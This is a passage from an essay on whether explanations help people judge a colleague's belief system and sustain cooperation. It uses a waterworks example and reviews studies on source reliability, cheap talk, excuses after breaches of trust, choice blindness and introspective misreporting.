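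If Ana had already thought it 80% likely that the pump was failing, the same words from Ben would have raised her confidence in him to 0.79. In this model, then, Ana trusts Ben more when he agrees with her. This is sensible if she is usually right about pumps, but if Ben has noticed something she missed, she will think less of him for it.

An explanation can help her avoid this mistake, because she can check parts of it herself. Suppose Ben tells her that the bearing is at 95 degrees. She measures it, finds that he is right, and now thinks it 80% likely that the pump is failing, before giving any weight to his opinion. When she then takes his opinion into account, her confidence in him rises to 0.79 instead of falling to 0.48.

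Erik Olsson's model allows for more kinds of source. Reliability can range from always right, through random, to always wrong, so Ana could in principle learn to believe the opposite of whatever Ben says. But she would find it hard to learn that he is always wrong just by comparing his reports with her own beliefs. If she starts out trusting him and he consistently lies, she will believe his first few lies, then count later ones as signs of his reliability because they agree with what she now believes. To correct this mistake, she needs some evidence that doesn't come from him, such as a reading from her own thermometer.

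People seem to reason roughly as these models describe, at least in simple experiments. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people use their opinion of a source to judge what it says, and also revise that opinion in light of what it says. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch asked people to judge a hypothesis and the sources reporting on it, and the results supported the Bovens and Hartmann model. Tešić and Hahn also cite an experiment by Jarvstad and Hahn in which people judged a source more reliable when it said something they already found likely.

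Neither model includes explanations as such. Tešić and Hahn suggest adding them to the Bovens and Hartmann model, but describe the resulting predictions as plausible conjectures.

### What hearing an explanation does

Tešić and Hahn ran five experiments on how an explanation affects a listener's opinion of a claim and of the person who makes it. They used everyday explanations on five topics, such as how vaccines build immunity and how doctors catch Ebola. In the first experiment, 130 people read the claims either alone or with explanations. Average confidence in the claims was 59 out of 100 without explanations and 70 with them.

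The second experiment presented the topics as conversations. In one, Dave tells Jimmy, a fellow researcher, that the Black Death ended mostly because of quarantines. Some participants read only that. Others also read Jimmy's reply, "How so?", and Dave's answer that people avoided infected individuals, rats and fleas, mostly stayed at home, and fled to the country if they could afford to. The 52 participants rated their confidence in each claim and the speaker's reliability as a source on that topic. Those who read the explanations gave higher average ratings for confidence (62 against 51) and reliability (58 against 45).

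If we treat the reliability ratings as probabilities, which is a stretch, an explanation multiplied the odds that the speaker was reliable by about 1.7. That is much closer to the factor for a right decision in Ana's example (1.5) than to the factor for a good explanation (4).

Tešić and Hahn then used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. After accounting for the reliability ratings, they detected no further effect of the explanations on confidence. They estimated that about 90% of the effect passed through reliability. If that is right, the explanation increased people's confidence in Dave's claim mainly by making Dave seem more reliable.

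People might have copied their answer to one question into the other, so in the third experiment 121 people each answered only one of the two. The explanations still raised average confidence from 54 to 70 and average reliability from 53 to 63, so copying can't fully explain the result. But since nobody answered both questions, this experiment couldn't confirm the figure of 90%.

Mediation analysis also can't show which rating influenced the other. The explanation might have made the claim more believable, and people might then have judged Dave reliable because he had said something believable, as the Bovens and Hartmann model would predict. Or the explanation might have raised both ratings independently. The ratings would rise together in either case. The estimate of 90% is also rough, because there were only 52 participants.

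Tešić and Hahn addressed this problem in the last two experiments by changing the speakers' credentials. Dave and Jimmy were now either high school students doing a project on the Black Death or senior researchers at an institute for global health. The fourth experiment had 161 participants, and the fifth repeated it with 959. In the fifth, explanations raised average confidence in the claims from 49 to 60 when the speaker was a novice, and from 65 to 70 when he was an expert. The fourth showed a similar difference, but had too few participants to rule out chance.

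These results show that people's opinion of a speaker affects whether they believe him, and that an explanation adds less when the speaker has good credentials. We would expect this if explanations work partly by showing that the speaker is reliable, since an expert's listeners already have some reason to think he is. But confidence may also have risen less for experts because it started higher and had less room to rise. And because the researchers varied credentials, we can't tell from the experiments how much of an explanation's effect comes from changing the listener's opinion of the speaker.

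The ratings also depended on what participants already knew. In the third experiment, the speaker's average reliability rating on the topic of vaccines was lower with an explanation than without one. Of the 30 people who rated him without being given an explanation, 11 wrote that his claim matched what they already knew, and they gave him an average of 86. They were judging him by whether he agreed with them, as Ana might judge Ben.

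The five experiments are good evidence that people form an opinion of a speaker from an explanation, but weaker evidence that the opinion is accurate. Raters in an earlier study had judged all the explanations good, so the experiments don't show whether a bad one would have lowered anyone's opinion of Dave. If listeners think better of everyone who explains, even badly, they learn nothing about whose beliefs are sound. Dave was also explaining a historical event, and the participants rated him only on that topic. Ana, however, hears Ben explain his own decision and wants to know how he will decide about other pumps.

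### Depth

*Depth and deference* (Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, 2015) comes closer to Ana's concern. In an example it takes from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a man tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy now knows why the house burned down, and could tell his teacher. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so he doesn't understand why the house burned down. Wilkenfeld and colleagues propose that we credit people with understanding when their explanations go deep enough, and that we do this to identify people worth consulting about related problems.

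In their third experiment, 65 people read about eight characters who had each made an "X" appear on a computer screen by leaning on the keyboard. The characters differed in how much they could explain. Dillon could say which keys had caused the "X", but couldn't give more detail when asked. Damien could explain the software, the hardware and the physics. Participants rated how far each character knew why the "X" had appeared and how far he understood why. They also rated how useful he would be to someone who needed to know how to make an "X" appear, had a technical problem with a computer, or had a difficult problem in economics.

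Ratings of a character's knowledge and understanding predicted the character's usefulness equally well on the question of making an "X" appear, with average correlations of about 0.86. On the technical problem, understanding was the better predictor (0.74 against 0.68 for knowledge). Most participants gave the same answer about economics however much the character knew about computers. A fourth experiment with 47 people found a larger gap on technical problems (0.72 against 0.62). Participants also expected the characters who understood more to be better at solving such problems themselves, not just at giving advice.

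This suggests that people treat the depth of an explanation as a guide to how someone will handle other problems in the same field, but not in unrelated ones. It also suggests that follow-up questions are useful, because Dillon could answer the first "why" as well as Damien could, and only a request for more detail would have revealed the difference between them. If Ben says the bearing is hot, Ana could ask him what the heat does to it.

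But the participants had an easier task than Ana. The researchers told them exactly what each character could and couldn't explain, whereas Ana has to work this out by talking to someone who may sound more knowledgeable than he is. The samples were also selective, because Wilkenfeld and colleagues excluded 63 recruits from the third experiment and 55 from the fourth for failing to consent, failing to finish or misreading the stories. They acknowledge, too, that a correlation between understanding and usefulness doesn't prove that we talk about understanding in order to find experts.

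### Empty reasons

If people respond to the form of an explanation and ignore its content, Ben can satisfy Ana as easily with unsound beliefs as with sound ones. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) provides the best-known evidence that people do this. In one of its three field experiments, someone approached people at a copying machine and asked to use it first. The person gave no reason, a real reason, such as being in a rush, or the empty reason "because I have to make copies". When the favour was small, the empty reason worked about as well as the real one, and both worked better than no reason. The empty reason didn't help when the favour was large.

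Later work casts some doubt on the idea that people barely listen to the reasons they are given. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Folkes reported a partial replication made up of four studies, three of them at copying machines. She found that people's willingness to give way varied with the kind of reason they heard, which shouldn't happen if any reason is enough. The original finding is still popular. A critical blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), counted 1,514 citations of it, including 55 from 2023, and complained that some recent papers in applied journals cite it without any scepticism.

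Even if we accept the original result, we can learn little from it about how colleagues assess each other. Letting a stranger make a few copies is almost no trouble, and the person at the machine has no reason to care how the stranger thinks. Ben's request is more like the large favour, and Ana has good reason to care how he thinks.

She has more reason to worry about two studies that Tešić and Hahn describe, because they asked people to judge quality, not just to do someone a favour. Weisberg and colleagues found that non-experts were more satisfied with bad explanations when these included irrelevant neuroscience. In one experiment, such explanations were about as satisfying as good ones without the neuroscience. Tešić and Hahn suggest that readers took the neuroscience as a sign that the explanation came from an expert. Eriksson found that non-experts thought more highly of research when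 its summary contained meaningless equations.

Technical language could therefore make Ben's beliefs seem sound when they aren't, especially to a listener who can't tell which parts of the explanation matter. If he talks about the viscosity of the lubricant film, Ana can ask how cool the bearing would have to be for him to leave the pump running. If he understands the subject, he should be able to give her a temperature or tell her what else his decision depends on. She can then compare his answer with the manual and with the other pumps.

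## Does continued cooperation depend on explanations?

According to Claim 3, Ana and Ben's cooperation depends on what she concludes about his beliefs. This is true only if some answers from Ben would lead her to continue working with him and others would lead her to stop. Whether his answer should affect her decision depends on what she stands to gain or lose and how confident in him she already is.

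### When an answer should change Ana's choice

Suppose Ana can either keep making decisions with Ben or work alone. In made-up numbers again, a right joint decision is worth 1 to her, a wrong one is worth -4 because a seized pump is expensive, and working alone is worth 0. As before, Ben is right 90% of the time if his beliefs are sound and 60% of the time if they aren't.

Each decision she makes with a sound Ben is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 on average. With an unsound Ben it is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1. If p is the probability that he is sound, her expected payoff is 0.5p − (1 − p), or 1.5p − 1. She should carry on with him only if this is positive, which requires p to be above 2/3.

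Her confidence starts at 0.70, which makes working with him worth just 0.05 per decision. Suppose she first asks him for an explanation. With the probabilities used earlier, there is a 62% chance that he gives a good one, which raises her confidence to 0.90 and makes working with him worth 0.35. There is a 38% chance that he gives a bad one, which lowers her confidence to 0.37, and she then works alone for 0. The average is 0.62 × 0.35, or about 0.22, so asking gains her 0.17 per decision for as long as she bases her decisions on his answer.

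She gains this only because a bad answer would make her stop. If she would carry on even after a bad answer, asking couldn't improve her choice. She needs odds of at least 2 to 1 that Ben is sound, and a bad explanation divides her odds by 4, so she would carry on despite one if her starting odds exceeded 8 to 1, a confidence of 8/9. A good explanation multiplies her odds by 4, so if they start below 1 to 2, a confidence of 1/3, even a good answer won't persuade her to work with him.

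| Ana's confidence that Ben is sound | Payoff without asking | Payoff if she asks first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |

So Ana needn't ask a partner she trusts a great deal, and it isn't worth asking one she thinks is hopeless. If people behave this way, colleagues who never ask each other "why?" may have either complete confidence in each other or none. Asking also takes time and can offend. If each question reduced her payoff by 0.05 and helped with only one decision, asking would be worthwhile only when her confidence was between about 0.42 and 0.83.

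The stakes matter as much as her confidence. Even an unsound Ben would be worth working with if the loss from a wrong decision were less than 1.5, and even a sound Ben would be too risky if it were more than 9. His explanations should affect whether she carries on only when the loss is between those two figures.

She could also learn about him by waiting to see how one of his decisions turned out. That would raise her expected payoff from 0.05 to 0.135, half the gain she would get from asking, and somebody would suffer the consequences if the decision was wrong.

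This calculation leaves out two things that matter in practice. First, Ben's beliefs can get worse, for example if the waterworks buys a new type of pump that he doesn't understand, so Ana would be unwise to permanently stop asking him for explanations once her confidence passed 8/9. Second, she usually has more options than carrying on or stopping. If his explanation reveals a broken thermometer, she can replace it and keep working with him, so a bad answer may save their cooperation.

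### Accidents and retaliation

Cooperation can also fail between two people who have sound beliefs and mean well. Suppose Ana and Ben cover each other's late shifts. One night Ben sets out to cover for Ana, but his car breaks down and his phone is dead. Ana knows only that he didn't turn up, so the next time he needs cover, she stays at home.

Game theorists study this kind of situation with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose whether to help each other. Suppose helping takes 2 points from the helper and gives the other player 4. Whatever the other does, each player does better in that round by not helping. But they each get 2 points if both help and nothing if neither does. Because they will meet again, each has a reason to help now in the hope of getting help later.

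A simple strategy for this game is tit for tat, which starts by helping and then copies whatever the other player did last. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran to compare strategies, but it copes badly with accidents. If both players use it and Ben accidentally fails to help once, Ana withholds help in the next round, while Ben helps because she helped last time. In the round after that, Ben withholds help and Ana helps, each again copying the other's last move. They keep taking turns punishing each other, so each averages 1 per round instead of 2.

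After an accident disrupts cooperation between two tit-for-tat players, another accident can restore it or end it altogether. If accidents keep happening, each player helps the other only half the time in the long run. This is true even if accidents are rare, because the players then also wait longer for an accident that restores cooperation.

Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, studied how people respond to such accidents, which researchers call *noise*. They analysed results from 184 people who each played 53 rounds with a partner. In each round, participants chose how many of their ten coins to give away, and each coin was worth twice as much to the partner as to them. The partner was in fact a computer program. For some participants it played tit for tat, starting with a gift of six coins and then giving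 as many as it had last received. For others it was slightly generous and gave one coin more than it had received.

In three of the four versions of the game, the computer removed two coins from a gift in 8 of the 53 rounds. This happened to the participant's gifts, the partner's or both, depending on the version. Participants knew it could happen, but nobody told them when it had happened to the partner's gift.

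With a tit-for-tat partner and no accidents, participants chose to give 7.63 coins on average. With accidents they gave between 4.60 and 5.47, depending on whose gifts had shrunk, and rated the partner less kind and more selfish. With the generous partner they gave 6.77 coins without accidents and between 6.30 and 6.81 with them, and their opinion of the partner hardly changed.

So knowing that accidents happen wasn't enough for participants, since they couldn't tell which small gifts were accidental. But a partner who gave back one extra coin prevented most of the damage without explaining anything. If Ana covers Ben's next shift anyway, their arrangement can survive the breakdown even if she never hears about the car.

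Van Lange and colleagues point out that competitive partners will exploit generosity. They also cite simulations in which a slightly stingy version of tit for tat did better than a generous one when accidents happened at least every other round.

Ben could also just tell Ana what happened. *How to cope with "noise" in social dilemmas* (Tazelaar, Van Lange and Ouwerkerk, 2004) reports two further studies, on communication about accidents. In the first, accidents reduced cooperation and made people doubt their partner's good intentions, and communication reduced both effects. In the second, the same results appeared only among people with low trust. Perhaps trusting people already assumed that their partners meant well, so an explanation would have told them little. Ana's calculation predicts the same, since an answer can't change her choice if she would carry on anyway.

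*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2009), a meta-analysis of 45 results, found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation (d = 1.01), which is a large effect. But people can also use communication to make promises and plans, so we can't credit all of this effect to explanations.

These experiments also test a slightly different kind of explanation from the one in claim 3. "My car broke down" is a causal explanation of why Ben didn't come. Ana learns from it that he meant to help, but nothing about how he thinks. The experiments therefore show that cooperation can depend on learning a partner's intentions, but not whether it depends on assessing his belief system.

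### When excuses are free

Ben could say that his car had broken down even if he had stayed at home to watch football. If he loses nothing by making the excuse and Ana can't check it, he can use it whether he was lazy or unlucky. Economists call such messages "cheap talk".

*Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with 312 participants at the University of Nottingham. Pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each choice had a one in eight chance of turning into its opposite. Players could see what their partner had done but not what they had intended. In half the sessions, each player also had to send a message stating the choice they had made. The message always arrived correctly, but the sender was free to lie.

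Arechar and colleagues also varied how much players gained from cooperating. A player who helped always lost 2 points, and the partner gained 4 points in the high-return version and 3 in the low-return version. When returns were high, messages raised overall cooperation from 33% to 44%. When returns were low, cooperation was 25% without messages and 21% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

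Messages honestly reported the sender's intention 78% of the time when returns were high and 68% when returns were low. But when a player failed to help and claimed to have meant to, the claim was true only 24% of the time with high returns and 8% with low returns.

This is possible because accidents were rarer than deliberate refusals. The published figures imply that only about one in ten failures to help was an accident when returns were high. Someone who had an accident would almost always say so, but many of those who refused on purpose said the same thing. Hearing the excuse should therefore have raised a player's estimate that it was an accident from about 10% to 24%, which still left a deliberate refusal about three times as likely.

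Players took excuses more seriously from partners who had behaved well before. When returns were high and a partner had just failed them but offered an excuse, players helped 52% of the time if the partner had helped in the round before, but only 16% of the time if the partner had failed and made the same excuse then too. The excuse itself also mattered, because players helped 32% of the time when a partner who had helped in the round before now admitted to refusing on purpose.

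The value of an excuse therefore seems to depend partly on the speaker's record. An excuse lets Ana overlook one missed shift by a colleague who usually comes, but it loses its value if he uses it often. She would do better still if she could check it, so a receipt from the garage would help Ben more than a longer story. In an earlier experiment, reported in *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015), players could see both what their partner had intended and what the partner had done. As Arechar and colleagues summarise the results, most players then responded only to the intention. Where cooperating was already in the players' interest, seeing intentions raised cooperation more than unverifiable messages did.

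Ben's claim about the hot bearing was easier to check than an excuse, as explanations of decisions about pumps often are. But "it just didn't sound right" is as hard to check as "I meant to come", and she should treat the two in much the same way.

### After a breach of trust

Suppose Ben has made a serious mistake, and Ana holds it against him. Organisational psychologists distinguish two kinds of account he could give. In an excuse, he admits that the result was bad but denies full responsibility. He might say that the supplier sent the wrong grease. In a justification, he accepts responsibility but argues that he was right. He might say that stopping the pump sooner would have cut off the hospital.

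Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003) combined the results of 54 independent samples in *To Justify or Excuse?* and found that explanations, especially adequate ones, made people see decisions as fairer, cooperate more and retaliate less. Explanations helped most after bad outcomes, and excuses helped more than justifications.

That last result does not fit well with the idea that explanations preserve cooperation by revealing a sound belief system. Ana learns little about how Ben thinks from "The supplier sent the wrong grease." It helps him because she stops treating the mistake as evidence about him. A justification shows her more of his beliefs and priorities, which gives her more to disagree with. However, much of this research is about people affected by a decision, such as employees whose pay has been cut. Collaborators may have more use for a justification, because they will have to deal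 with the same priorities next time.

What Ben should say also depends on what he seems to have done wrong. Misreading a thermometer would be a failure of competence, while stopping a healthy pump to give his brother-in-law a repair job would be a failure of integrity. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) asked participants to judge an accountant applying for a job who had been accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial in the version where she was accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough, but a denial restored more in the version where she was accused of breaking them on purpose.

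Kim and colleagues attribute this to how people read evidence about character. A good performance is strong evidence of competence because incompetent people rarely manage one, while a bad performance might just reflect a bad day. One honest act is weak evidence of honesty, because dishonest people often behave honestly when it suits them, but one dishonest act seems to reveal a lot. So an apology for a mistake suggests that the person will do better next time, while an apology for cheating mostly confirms that they cheated.

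The benefit of a denial also depends on what comes out later. Trust recovered better after an apology than after a denial when later evidence showed guilt, but a denial worked better when the evidence pointed to innocence. Ben would therefore take a risk by denying that he did his brother-in-law a favour, since Ana might see the invoices.

These participants were judging a stranger in a staged interview, so the results may not apply to people who have worked together for years. But they suggest that the answer most likely to preserve cooperation isn't always the most informative one. If Ben admits to the favour, Ana learns what she needs to know about his aims but may have good reason to stop working with him, whereas a convincing lie would keep them working together. The fact that a partnership continues is therefore poor evidence that an explanation told the listener what she needed to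 know.

### Cooperation without explanation

People routinely keep cooperating without explanations that satisfy them, which contradicts the strong sense of claim 3. The near-silent teamwork that Sreedharan and colleagues describe is only a weak counterexample, because many long-standing teammates explained themselves when they first met and could still ask for an explanation if something went badly wrong.

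Markets are a clearer case of cooperation that continues without explanations. The waterworks buys bearings from a factory whose engineers Ana has never met. She doesn't know how they choose their steel and probably wouldn't understand if they told her. She looks at the price, how long the previous batch lasted and what other waterworks think of the supplier. If the next batch fails early, she can buy from somebody else.

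A guarantee can let Ana hire Ben without knowing whether his beliefs are sound. Suppose Ben is an outside contractor who promises to pay her 3 whenever his advice is wrong. A wrong decision now costs her 1 instead of 4, so his advice is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per decision to her even if his beliefs are unsound. The guarantee is also evidence about his beliefs, because it would cost a sound contractor 0.3 per decision on average and an unsound one 1.2. A contractor who knows he is unsound therefore has good reason not to offer it, though he could still give a fluent explanation without paying anything.

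But a guarantee helps only if the contractor can afford to pay and money can make up for the loss. A payout wouldn't satisfy the family on the hill if their house flooded. A defender of claim 3 can also object that buying from someone isn't collaborating with them, since Ana and the bearing factory never have to make a decision together.

Scientists have to make decisions together, and often can't check each other's work. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig illustrated this with a physics paper with 99 authors that measured how long certain particles last. The experiment needed so many kinds of expertise and so many years of labour that no single author could have carried it out or fully judged the evidence for its result. Hardwig concluded that we must either accept that people can know things on evidence that only others possess, or say that the group knows the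 result but none of its members does.

He also argued that it can be more rational to defer to an expert than to think for oneself. A physicist who checked every colleague's contribution would never finish, and she would judge most of the contributions less well than the people who did the work. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he added that this reliance depends on the colleague's character. The colleague has to be honest, competent and careful, and to know the limits of her own knowledge.

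Hardwig's physicists cooperate without understanding one another's evidence, but explanations still play a part in their work. The person who built the detector can explain it to other detector builders, who can object if she has made a mistake. Each physicist relies on the fact that somebody competent could have asked for an explanation. This counts against the view that Ana herself must understand Ben's reasons, but it is compatible with the weaker view that someone in the waterworks should be able to.

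The character that Hardwig has in mind is also hard to assess. If Ana can't judge a colleague's evidence, she can't easily judge his competence either, and has to rely on his record, his training and what others think of him. Some of those people may be relying on someone else's opinion, so his reputation is good evidence only if enough of them have seen his work themselves.

### When honest people can't explain themselves

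Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* that an explanation can fail even when both people are honest, thinking clearly and really trying. Their mathematical model applies equally to explanations between two people and explanations involving AI.

Suppose Ben wants to explain to Ana that pump 7 has cavitation, in which bubbles form in the water and collapse against the spinning blades. Ana has never heard of cavitation, but she knows that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, where the air pressure is lower. If Ben starts there, he can go on to explain the low pressure at the pump's inlet, the bubbles it causes, and the damage they do. If he starts with vapour-pressure curves and moves on to blade design, they may run out of time before he thinks of the mountain example.

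Truong and colleagues represent what each person knows as a network of concepts. The explainer has to find a concept that both people know and that connects to the one he wants to explain. He doesn't know which concepts the listener shares, so he tries them one at a time. Both want the explanation to succeed, both lose something with every attempt, and the listener accepts any chain of connections that starts from something she knows.

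In the simplest version, every concept in the explainer's network connects to every other. If he has N concepts and shares K of them with the listener, he needs N / (K + 1) attempts on average. With 300 concepts, that is 100 attempts if they share 2, about 27 if they share 10, and about 10 if they share 30. A few more shared concepts save many attempts when the two share very few.

The two people also have to decide when to give up. Suppose they have no idea what fraction of Ben's concepts they share and consider every fraction equally likely. The first attempt has a 1 in 2 chance of success. After each failure they should suspect that they share less than they had hoped, so the chance falls to 1 in 3 for the second attempt and 1 in 4 for the third. If success is worth 10 to them and each attempt takes effort worth 3, the expected gain from an attempt is 5, then 3.3, then 2.5, so they should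 stop after two failures. Yet if they did in fact share half of Ben's concepts, both attempts would fail about a quarter of the time, and two honest and rational people would give up on an explanation they could have found.

Collaborators persist longer if they are confident that they share some concepts. Truong and colleagues simulated an explainer who had 300 concepts and expected about 10 of them to be shared. When the explainer was fairly sure of that number, an early failure made the next attempt seem more likely to succeed, because it ruled out one unshared concept while barely reducing the explainer's confidence in the rest. When the explainer was less sure, each failure made the next attempt seem less likely to succeed.

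Truong and colleagues conclude that the listener must sometimes choose between rejecting something useful and accepting it on trust. They call trust an inferior substitute, because someone who only takes Ben's word can't adapt what he told her to a new case or teach it to anyone else. But they also see an advantage in trust, because a person who accepts only what connects to her existing beliefs limits what she can learn. An apprentice, for example, may have to follow instructions for months before she has the concepts to understand them.

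The model proves that such failures are possible, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are. Real explainers have clues to guide their search. Ana can say, "I don't know about vapour pressure, but I know about boiling", and her original question already gave Ben some idea of what puzzled her. But real listeners get lost in long chains of reasoning, and real concepts don't all connect to one another, which Truong and colleagues rightly say would make the search harder.

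They also suggest that experts find it harder to explain themselves, because the search takes longer as N grows. But this follows only if the number of shared concepts stays the same. If Ben had 3,000 concepts and shared 100 of them with Ana, he would need about 30 attempts on average, only slightly more than the 27 he needs when he has 300 concepts and shares 10.

Ben may explain something badly because he hasn't found the right place to start, so Ana should hold a bad explanation against him less, as she should if he were inarticulate. Before drawing any conclusion, she could ask him to explain the same thing to someone who knows more about pumps.

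### One support among several

People can therefore cooperate without explanations, and getting an explanation doesn't guarantee that they will. When returns were low in the Nottingham experiment, free messages didn't help. Even a clear answer won't keep Ana working with Ben if it reveals that he puts his brother-in-law first. The strong reading of claim 3 misdescribes what people do, and it would often be bad advice.

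The weak reading is more plausible. An explanation is one of several things that can support cooperation, and how much it matters depends on which of the others are available. A track record takes time to build and requires enough similar decisions whose results somebody can see. A guarantee works only when money can cover the losses, and generosity works only when the losses are small enough to forgive. A reputation depends on other people having seen the work.

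Ana has few reasons to rely on Ben in his first month besides his explanations. He has no record at the waterworks, nobody there knows him, and she can't overlook a seized pump. His explanations may then determine whether she leaves him in charge of half the pumps. After ten years of good decisions, they rarely will, though she may still need an explanation when he wants to do something he has never done before.

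## Can explanations support trust if people misreport their own reasons?

When Ana relies on Ben's explanations, she has to allow that he may be right only by luck, good at sounding convincing, or lying. He may also be honest but not know why he wants to stop pump 7.

Suppose he wants to stop it because the pump that burst last winter left him uneasy about that make, though he has never noticed the unease. When Ana asks why, he looks for a reason, feels that the bearing is warm, and says so. He believes what he says, but it is a *post hoc rationalisation*, a plausible reason that he came up with after the decision and that did not cause it.

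Ana can't detect this by watching for signs of lying, because he isn't lying, or by measuring the bearing, because it is warm. She will also wrongly expect him to leave cool pumps running, when he will find some reason to stop any pump of that make. If all explanations were like this, and people with unsound beliefs could rationalise as well as anyone else, a good explanation would have a likelihood ratio of 1. Claim 2, that explanations can help people assess each other's belief systems, would then be false.

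### Stockings and job applicants

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) contains the classic evidence that people misreport their reasons. In one study, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested that position had affected their choice.

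In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning "ocean-moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the expected answer rose from 10% to 20% of responses. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

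Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause them, not by looking back at how they made them. If so, an outsider could explain those choices just as well. Nisbett and Bellows tested that prediction by asking women to read a job application and judge the applicant. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee at her interview, and whether the woman judging her expected to meet her. The women then said how each fact had affected their judgements, and people who hadn't seen the application guessed the effects.

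For judgements of intelligence, the readers' reports matched the true effects closely (a correlation of 0.94), but so did the outsiders' guesses (0.98). For judgements of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed, the readers' reports had little or no relation to the true effects (between −0.31 and 0.14), and the outsiders did about as badly. Each correlation compares only five averages, so the exact figures mean little. But the readers' reports and the outsiders' guesses agreed closely on all four judgements, which suggests that both groups were using the same theories.

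Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. They also acknowledge that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly, and that the studies can't show people are never accurate.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stocking study, objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection is about the process. A shopper may have compared the stockings, thought the last pair was the sheerest and chosen it for that reason, even if its position made it seem sheerest. Her explanation of her reasons would then be true, although she couldn't fully explain what caused her choice.

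This makes the shopper less ignorant of her own mind, but it doesn't solve Ana's problem. If Ben's unease makes a warm bearing seem dangerous only on one make of pump, he may really be acting on the warmth each time. Ana would still be wrong to expect him to respond the same way to a warm bearing on other makes.

### Explaining a choice you didn't make

Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced shoppers as a group, but not which shoppers it influenced. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to detect misreports by individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

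Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 swapped trials (13%). Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was at most 26%. Most of the others explained a choice they hadn't made, and raters found their explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some gave reasons that couldn't have led to their choice, because they mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde woman. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for example by praising her smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn.

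Johansson and colleagues call this effect *choice blindness*. Its size varies a good deal between studies. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* found that people in Singapore immediately noticed 16.9% of swaps on a computer. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 40.5% of manipulations.

People may also notice a swap and keep quiet. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the original experiment had ruled this out, but Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found that it was common in their two computerised versions of the experiment. The 41 participants shown colour photographs reported 56% of the swaps at once and later correctly picked out 83% of the rest. The 23 shown black-and-white faces reported 60% at once but later picked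 out only 29% of the rest. Participants' pupils also widened at swaps they didn't mention, as pupils do when people are surprised. Many said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

Some participants may not have worked out which pictures had changed until the researchers told them about the swaps, and people may react differently to a card trick than to a computer. Even so, given these results, earlier studies probably overestimated how many people failed to notice.

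In the experiment with colour photographs, ten people never mentioned a swap, and eight of them said they had given reasons for choosing the picture they had rejected. They knew which picture they had chosen, but a listener relying on their explanations would still have been misled.

### When people do know their reasons

Choosing between stockings or between strangers' faces matters little, and people may have no clear reasons for such choices. Ben, by contrast, might spend an hour weighing the temperature of the bearing against the pressure on the hill. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied choices more like Ben's. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent. The homes differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic nearby. Participants then said how much weight they had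 given to each feature, and the researchers compared their answers with the weights that best explained their choices.

The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Given a description of the task, 147 decision scientists predicted an average of only 0.44 for homes. Other participants saw someone else's choices and earned money for estimating that person's weights accurately. Their average correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The choosers therefore seem to have known something that outsiders couldn't work out, an advantage that Nisbett and Bellows had failed to find.

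But individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. The researchers had also told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose, and asked them only about the nine listed features. A shopper could accurately report how much weight she gave to knit and sheerness and still not know that position affected her choice.

None of these studies asked experts to explain considered decisions in their own field. Experts might report their reasons more accurately than shoppers do, because they have learned explicit rules and thought about them. But they might also do worse, because steps an expert once took deliberately can become automatic with practice, so that the expert is sure of a decision but has forgotten the reasons for it (Peters 2022, *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*). If that has happened to Ben, "it just doesn't sound right" may be his most accurate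 report, and a fluent account of bearing temperatures may be a rationalisation.

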